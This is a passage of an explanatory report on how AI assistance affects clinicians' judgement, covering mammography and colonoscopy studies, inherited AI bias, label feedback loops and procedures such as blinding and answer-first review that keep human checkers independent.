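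The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. They planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The group without CAD also found more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, and recalled slightly more healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these readers may have been more willing to recall women in general. That could explain a good part of the gap, although the gap was widest for the unmarked cancers, where the lack of a mark would do the most harm.

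Some readers didn't notice how badly the software was doing. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Of those ten, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

Studies in which the same radiologists read with and without CAD have found similar results. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe one in *Computer Aided Detection*, in which Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. With CAD, the radiologists were better at finding visible cancers that it marked and worse at finding those it didn't mark.

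Results from ordinary clinics were also disappointing. Fenton and colleagues (2007), summarised in the same chapter, reviewed the records of more than 200,000 American women at 43 centres over four years. Recalls and biopsies rose with CAD, but sensitivity did not, and overall accuracy fell. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared digital mammograms from more than 300,000 women and found a sensitivity of about 85% with CAD and 87% without it. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the clinics or their patients may have affected the results.

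### Newer AI in the laboratory

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with 27 radiologists that *Augmentation or erosion* describes. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggested rating. The least experienced got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The moderately experienced got 81% and 25% right, so both groups lost more accuracy than the very experienced readers mentioned earlier.

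The researchers in this experiment made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A clinic would soon stop using an AI that was wrong this often. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since the scale has several steps. The results show how far a trusted suggestion can shift a radiologist's rating, but not how often that happens in practice.

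In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists double-read 758 mammograms and discussed the suspicious ones, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI's scores and marks on the screen. Half of the women had cancer. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

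After seeing the AI's output, readers withdrew a suspicion of cancer in their individual readings 168 times and added one only six times. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer.

The AI's threshold probably explains much of this. It matched that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the AI flagged only 69% of the cancers in this set. The radiologists had been recalling far more women than they would in a clinic, presumably because they noticed how common cancer was, and the AI drew them back towards its threshold. The effect might be much smaller in ordinary screening, where radiologists already recall fewer women.

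### Trials in working screening programmes

MASAI, the strongest test of AI in ordinary screening, was a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's output, as decision support, before judging.

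Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

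Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which met the trial's aim of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. A high enough AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten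 Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Replacing one radiologist with AI also lowered the recall rate by 4%.

PRAIM covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, so the women in the two groups may have differed. The software labelled some mammograms as normal before the radiologist judged them. It also raised an alert when the radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates of 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

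The British GEMINI study hid the AI's result until two people had read the mammogram and the service had made its routine decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. A further review of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged found 11 more.

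| | When readers saw the AI's output | Who was compared | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI | While reading | Different women, assigned at random | 6.4 per 1,000 with AI, 5.0 without |
| PRAIM | Partly before judging, partly after | Different women, not assigned at random | 6.7 per 1,000 with AI, 5.7 without |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Not while reading | The same women | 4% more when AI replaced one of two radiologists |
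| GEMINI | After the routine decision | The same women | 10.7 per 1,000 with AI, 9.7 without |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study into one estimate, but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. Still, none of these programmes found fewer cancers when AI joined human readers, whether or not the readers could see its output first.

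### What happens when only the AI suspects cancer?

An independent AI is most useful when it flags a cancer that people have missed, and other people then have to decide whether the flag is correct.

In GEMINI, the AI flagged 1,345 mammograms that the routine process had passed. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other flags, usually because the breast looked much the same as on an earlier mammogram or because the marked area looked benign. Most reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so people had looked at those mammograms with some suspicion and cleared them before the AI flagged them.

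Warren and colleagues studied arbitration on a much larger scale, using old mammograms from 45,602 women. One arm kept the decisions of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. In the AI arm they could see the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks, and knew which came from the AI.

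The researchers had more than three years of follow-up, so they could check whether anyone had flagged cancers that came to light only later:

| Share of cancers recalled | Two people, before arbitration | Person and AI, before arbitration | Two people, after arbitration | Person and AI, after arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found at that screening | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
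| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, a woman counts as "recalled" if at least one of the two readers wanted to recall her. By that measure, the person and the AI flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two people did, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers appeared at the next screening. But they also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 mistaken recalls. More than nine in ten of the women whose cases they reviewed did not have cancer, so accepting every AI flag would have sent many healthy women for tests.

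Some of the 93 decisions were also quite reasonable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had recalled the woman without marking the cancer correctly. People do this too. In the old CAD trial, about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were for something other than the cancer. In 24 of the 84, however, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still decided against recall.

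The readers often had information that the AI lacked. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't analyse, and an area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. Readers may also have distrusted the AI. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after an AI's mistake as after a colleague's, mainly because they removed more of the AI's false alarms. But all 13 correct marks that they dismissed were also made by the AI.

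A more basic problem with human arbitration is that if two readers missed a cancer because it is hard for people to see, the arbitrators will probably find it hard to see too. An independent AI can bring the case back for another look, but the decision still depends on human eyesight and judgement. The AI's box around the suspicious area helps only if the arbitrators can see why it is there.

More arbitration also uses up some of the time saved. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 when AI replaced the second reader. Even so, Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time across both centres would fall by about 40%.

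### Why did laboratories find harm and trials find benefit?

The laboratory studies used sets of cases in which AI errors were common. The software missed two-thirds of the cancers in the 2004 experiment, and 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong in the main part of Dratsch's experiment. In Norwegian screening records, by contrast, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found.

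A serious loss on the cancers the AI misses can therefore go unnoticed in the average. Suppose an AI marks 900 of 1,000 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the 100 unmarked ones falls from 46% to 21%, as it did in the 2004 experiment. The readers then miss 25 more cancers, but they make up the loss if the marks raise their sensitivity on the other 900 by just three percentage points. So the better detection in MASAI doesn't show that its radiologists were unaffected when the AI failed to mark a cancer.

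The newer software also makes far fewer false marks. Google's AI made 0.12 per mammogram, compared with 1.59 for traditional CAD in an earlier British study. When most mammograms have no marks, readers have less reason to dismiss one that appears.

The way a programme uses the AI probably matters too. Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI read without seeing its output, so it couldn't influence their first judgement. MASAI's radiologists could see it, but the trial also shifted reading effort from the roughly 90% of mammograms with lower scores to the highest-scoring tenth. That shift and the AI's marks may each account for some of the extra cancers detected. The trial can't separate their effects, because both applied to every woman in the AI group.

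### Interval cancers as joint failures

The interval cancer rate is MASAI's most useful result for studying dependence between human and AI errors. An interval cancer in the AI group is one that the AI and the radiologists together failed to find, so the rate is close to a joint failure rate. But it includes cancers that were invisible or absent at the time of screening. It also combines cancers that the AI missed with those that the radiologists dismissed despite a high AI score, and these two kinds of failure need different remedies.

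Dismissed warnings could be a large part of the total. In the Norwegian records, the AI gave its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. Google's AI, at a different threshold, flagged 25% of interval cancers in British records, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. AI and human readers therefore don't always miss the same cancers, but these figures don't measure how many of the AI's own misses a radiologist would catch after seeing its score.

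The published MASAI results don't give that conditional miss rate. Dependence would do the most harm among women with low AI scores, because a single radiologist read their mammograms and could see the score. Researchers could run the AI on the control group's mammograms, pick out the women who would have had low scores, and compare their interval cancers with those of the low-score women in the AI group. The comparison would still combine the effect of seeing the score with the effect of having one reader instead of two.

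ScreenTrustCAD recorded separate human and AI judgements. Its detection ratios imply that adding one radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found by only about 6%. But women whom neither the radiologists nor the AI flagged had no further tests, so the study's detection figures leave out any cancer that all of them missed. GEMINI has the same gap for now. Its three-year follow-up should show how many of the 1,290 women whom the AI flagged but the reviewers cleared had cancer, and how many cancers the AI and the readers both missed.

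## Do experts' judgements drift toward the AI's over years of use?

The breast screening trials compare readings made with and without AI over a fairly short period. A radiologist's judgement may also change after years of using the same AI, so that even readings made without the AI are no longer independent of it.

Experts might lose skill through lack of practice, which *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling. They might also pick up the AI's particular mistakes (inherited bias), or become more like each other, so that a second opinion adds less (homogenisation).

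Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and two experts read all of the scans without its help. At first, each misreads 20% of them, and their errors are independent of the AI's and of each other's. With invented numbers, each change by itself might have these effects:

| | Each expert's overall error rate | Each expert's miss rate on the AI's errors | AI errors that both experts miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
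| At first | 20% | 20% | 4 of 100 |
| Deskilling | 30% | 30% | 9 of 100 |
| Inherited bias | 20% | 50% | 25 of 100 |
| Homogenisation | 20% | 20% | 20 of 100 |

Experts with inherited bias have become slightly better at reading the scans the AI gets right, which hides the damage. A hospital that tracked only overall error rates would notice the deskilling but miss the other two changes, even though they let more of the AI's errors through in this example.

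### Have doctors become worse at working without AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years of experience at four Polish centres.

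In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. They then used the software on some days and not on others. Over about three months, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower than before the software arrived.

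The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

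The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers such stable secondary results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although the numbers are small.

The detection rate was also only 25.3% on days when the doctors used the AI, lower than their unaided rate before it was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a drop like this would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided detection had already worsened from using AI.

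Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may search less closely for growths and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses.

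Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025 and counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
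| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Unaided detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise, so a modest loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate seems unlikely. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their ordinary progress over about two years could have hidden some deskilling.

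The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose skill while using the AI and regain it after they stop. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that keeps its AI and expects doctors to catch its mistakes.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years. Half of its rooms had AI, and the analysis covered 4,712 matched patients. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

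*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small growths, so differences between the patients may also have contributed.

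Together, these studies suggest that a large general loss of skill is unlikely in the first few years of using AI, at least in colonoscopy. But the detection rates don't show whether doctors had become more likely to miss the same growths as the AI.

### Do people keep an AI's mistakes after it is gone?

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes three experiments that tested inherited bias more directly. Students and online participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common, supposedly to diagnose a disease. Some had advice from a fictitious AI that was right about most images but always wrong about those with one particular 40/60 mix of colours.

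In the second experiment, people using the AI misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for people without it. After the AI's advice stopped, the people who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell when the advice stopped, from 37% to 33%.

These people made very few mistakes on the other clear-cut images, so they had kept the AI's specific error without losing their general skill. When new images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, they also tended to classify them in the direction of the AI's mistake. About 81% of participants in the third experiment had noticed that the AI made errors, so noticing them often did not protect people.

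Each experiment was a single session with an artificial task, and the participants weren't experts. A doctor has years of other knowledge and sometimes learns what happened to a patient, but may also see the same AI's mistakes thousands of times. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The researchers thought the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. One case study can't show how common this is, or whether the change made the decisions worse.

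### Do experts become more alike?

In the Polish study, detection rates at the four centres became more similar after they started using AI, which may be a sign of homogenisation. The rates ranged from 21.7% to 39.7% before, and the unaided rates ranged from about 19% to 28% afterwards. But Budzyń and colleagues note that the larger falls at the best centres may be regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

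The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rates did not converge. They ranged from 11.6% to 37.3% before the doctors used AI and from 9.4% to 38.3% afterwards. Detection rates are a crude measure of similarity, because two doctors with the same rate may miss different growths.

A shared source can push many people's judgements the same way. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw pictures of financial managers made by a real AI image generator. White men made up 85% of the managers pictured. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

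If many hospitals use the same AI, doctors who have never met could learn the same mistake from it. A patient who went to another hospital for a second opinion might then get the same wrong answer.

### How a shared error can disappear from the records

Experts' judgements also affect later AI systems, because developers train and test many medical systems on labels that doctors have written. Vicente and Matute point out that a model can learn a systematic misdiagnosis from past records. If an earlier AI influenced the doctors, their labels can contain its mistakes, and a new system can be trained to repeat those mistakes and scored as correct when it does.

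Glickman and Sharot built a small version of this loop. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and a model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. A new group of people chose "more sad" about half the time before using the model and 61% of the time by the final block of trials with it. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer to the same question, so immediate anchoring can't explain the change. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's, the bias did not grow.

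The model exaggerated the bias because the labels were inconsistent. If labels depend little on the case, a model can match more of them by favouring the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained a model on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. Doctors' labels may also be inconsistent on hard cases, although medical images would usually give a model more information for predicting the labels.

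Here is how the loop might work for one diagnosis. Some melanomas, a dangerous type of skin cancer, are pale and easy to mistake for harmless spots. Suppose that dermatologists label photographs for training an AI, and that developers test it against dermatologists' labels on new photographs, including 100 of pale melanomas. In the first round, the dermatologists have never used AI. By the second, they have used the first AI for several years and become more likely to dismiss pale melanomas. Developers use their new labels to train and test its successor. With invented numbers:

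| Of 100 pale melanomas | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dermatologists label harmless | 30 | 45 |
| AI calls harmless | 40 | 50 |
| Both call harmless | 25 | 43 |
| AI disagrees with the label | 20 | 9 |

The AI's true error rate rises from 40% to 50%, but its measured error rate falls from 20% to 9%. In the first round, the measured errors are 15 melanomas that only the AI missed, plus five that the dermatologists missed and the AI got right, which are wrongly counted as AI errors. In the second round, those figures are seven and two. The 43 melanomas that both missed in that round count as correct answers, so the measured joint failure rate is zero.

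The mistake could also enter medical guidelines. If the records seem to show that pale spots are rarely cancerous, a committee might advise against laboratory tests for them. Doctors would then have fewer test results that could expose the error. Some patients would later return with advanced cancer, but the hospital might never connect it with the old photograph.

Evidence from outside the loop, such as a biopsy or an interval cancer, can still reveal the problem. The loop is most dangerous where expert opinion is the only standard, or where doctors order the decisive test only if they or the AI have already flagged the case.

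### What could keep the drift going?

As AI takes over more work, people get less practice doing it themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article is an opinion piece, and the colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced people don't always lose skill quickly. But the doctors in those studies were still doing the procedure themselves, while the lawyer has stopped drafting.

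The pay needed to keep people checking carefully also rises sharply as the AI improves and its errors become rarer. An article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may therefore decide to rely on the AI alone, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

In a simplified example, checking an answer takes $2 worth of effort and catches any error, but the employer sees only the errors that get through. It therefore pays a bonus for every answer where no error gets through. Someone who skips the check loses the bonus only if the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong once in 20 answers, the bonus must be at least $40 to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $2,000, and the employer has to pay it on almost every answer.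 Professional pride can make people check for much less. An employer might also pay for caught errors instead, but someone would then have to confirm that the errors were real.

Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Mock jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if the AI had flagged the problem (72.9% in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case) than if it had missed it too. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to side against the radiologist.

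A doctor can't know beforehand which warnings are correct, so one who fears being sued for ignoring a correct warning may order scans for false alarms as well. The same verdicts also make it legally safer for a doctor to be wrong when the AI is wrong too than when the AI is right. These were mock trials, and Bettelheim reports few legal precedents, so the real risk is uncertain.

### When is moving towards the AI an improvement?

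Agreeing more with an AI can be a sign of learning. If a doctor who misreads 20% of scans comes to agree with an AI that misreads 5%, many patients will be better off. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate algorithm became better at estimating the movement of dots. The average error in the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's estimate fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The strongest doctors in the Japanese study may also have improved by learning from the AI, although their three additional years of experience could also explain the improvement.

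How well people work alone after using AI depends on the type of help it gave them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Students given unrestricted help later did worse on their own than students who had never had AI help. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

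To distinguish learning from lost independence, researchers would need to test experts working without AI on cases that their own AI gets wrong. They could use old mammograms with several years of follow-up, and compare radiologists who use the AI with similar radiologists who don't. If the users had learned from the AI, they should do better on the cases it gets right and no worse on those it gets wrong. Deskilling should make them worse on both, while inherited bias should make them worse mainly on the cases the AI gets wrong. If the users were becoming more alike, they would also make the same mistakes as each other more often.

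To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 50%, such a test would need roughly 400 readings in each group of cancers that the AI had missed. Twenty radiologists in each group could provide that many by each reading 20 such cancers, mixed in with other mammograms. The researchers would need more than 400 readings, though, because readings by the same person or of the same cancer are not fully independent.

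The timing of the test could also change the answer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in arithmetic and reading in which people lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so at least part of the drop was probably a loss of effort. Testing radiologists on the day the AI is turned off, and again after a few weeks without it, would help separate a temporary drop in effort from a lasting change in judgement.

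## Which procedures keep a checker's judgement independent?

Most procedures for protecting a checker's judgement control when the checker sees the AI's answer. Hiding the AI's answer on a scan, for example, stops it from swaying a radiologist's reading of that scan. But a radiologist who has used the same AI for years may have picked up some of its mistakes, and hiding the answer can't undo that.

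Full blinding is the strictest procedure. The checker gets the original evidence and records a judgement without ever seeing the AI's output, as in blind double reading of mammograms. Software or another person then compares the two answers. This rules out automation bias and anchoring for that case, unless the checker learns the AI's answer some other way. For example, if a hospital sends a radiologist only the scans that the AI flagged, the radiologist can guess what the AI concluded, so the hospital has to mix in scans that the AI did not flag.

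Blinding takes a lot of time because the checker has to do the whole job again. In the study described at the beginning, AI drafts saved radiologists about 29 seconds per X-ray, and a separate blind reading would probably take longer than that. Blinding also doesn't suit drafts well, since someone has to read the draft eventually. But a checker can list what the report should contain before opening the draft.

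### Answering before seeing the advice

In independent-first judgement, the checker records an answer before seeing the AI's and can then revise it. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case before they accept advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design asked for an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made people wait 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation.

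| Share who picked the right ingredient | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

(The figures for questions that the AI got right are implied by the others.)

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. They also seem to have rejected more good advice, so their overall accuracy was about the same as without forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

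Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted the system less also tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction might pick the less safe design. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped the others. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient to replace.

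In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied experts instead. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image, and eight had to answer before seeing that output. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

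On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%. With so few radiologists, differences this small could be due to chance. The correct answers came from a majority vote of other radiologists, so a mistake that most radiologists share would have counted as correct.

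Answering first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5% of the time. They also rated the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They were less influenced by the AI, but may also have paid it too little attention.

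### What later trials found

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. The difference was not significant, and both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without AI. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

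The trial found that the order of steps had no effect on overall scores. It doesn't show whether answering first helps doctors catch the AI's errors, because it didn't score those cases separately. The AI alone did at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so relying on it more would usually have raised their scores.

The trial also showed influence in the opposite direction, from doctor to AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. But in 48% of a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion. The simplest remedy is to run the AI on the case alone and save its answer before anyone enters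 theirs.

Other studies of the order of steps have also produced mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large experiment by Green and Chen in which people and AI performed better together when people answered before seeing the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues describe that gain as marginal and cite another study, with lay participants, that found no effect.

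Changing how people receive advice may mainly change how often they follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice and found that the choice affected how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Buçinca and colleagues' results seem to partly fit this pattern. Following advice less often can still be worthwhile if the AI's errors do much more harm than losing some good advice.

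Answering first also helps little if people give a token answer. In the study by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 doctors in the answer-first group broke the rules on at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Nobody in the other group did. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, but an employer can't exclude careless staff when measuring how well its reviews work.

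Token answers can be hard to spot. In the veterinary study, every answer on the form started as "no", and only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who left the whole form untouched would have been right 93% of the time. Nothing suggests that any of the radiologists did this, but accurate first answers don't prove that a checker has looked. Asking checkers for a location or a brief reason would help.

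Checkers may also find it easy to abandon a first answer they gave half-heartedly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study of 27 people, found that participants were less likely to switch to the AI's answer if they had been more confident in their own.

### Delays, requests and reminders to think

Making people wait for advice gives them time to form their own view, but nobody can tell whether they used the time that way. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 cases also adds up to more than eight hours.

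Showing AI advice only on request takes less time and doesn't influence the checker on cases where they don't ask. But people will presumably ask more often on hard cases, which the AI is also more likely to get wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which merely having access to AI advice almost stopped people from admitting they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for advice less and answered more accurately, but access to the AI still had a large effect.

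Other cognitive forcing techniques include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The paper warns that too much disruption can tire people and make them do worse. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes.

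Not every forcing design helps. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested reading first, highlighting, and formulating one's own response. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites this work as a sign that forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

Showing a checker two possible answers instead of one may not prevent anchoring. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI's second suggestion was often the correct answer to some hard questions, but people may have discounted it because they had anchored on the first.

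### Releasing evidence in stages

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they know too much about a suspect. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Government inspectors found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this was one reason the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach, in which examiners analyse the evidence before they see the suspect's print.

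Linear sequential unmasking makes this a rule by having the examiner start with the evidence itself and receive other relevant information in stages. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. For instance, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, and a pathologist examines the body before reading other material.

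For an AI-assisted scan, the steps might be:

1. The radiologist reads the scan and records a judgement.
2. The radiologist sees the patient's earlier scans and history, and records any change.
3. The radiologist sees the AI's answer, and records any further change with a reason.

Having a radiologist read a scan in three steps limits the influence of the AI and of other people's opinions, and the record shows which piece of information changed the radiologist's mind. But it takes longer, and someone has to control what the radiologist sees and when.

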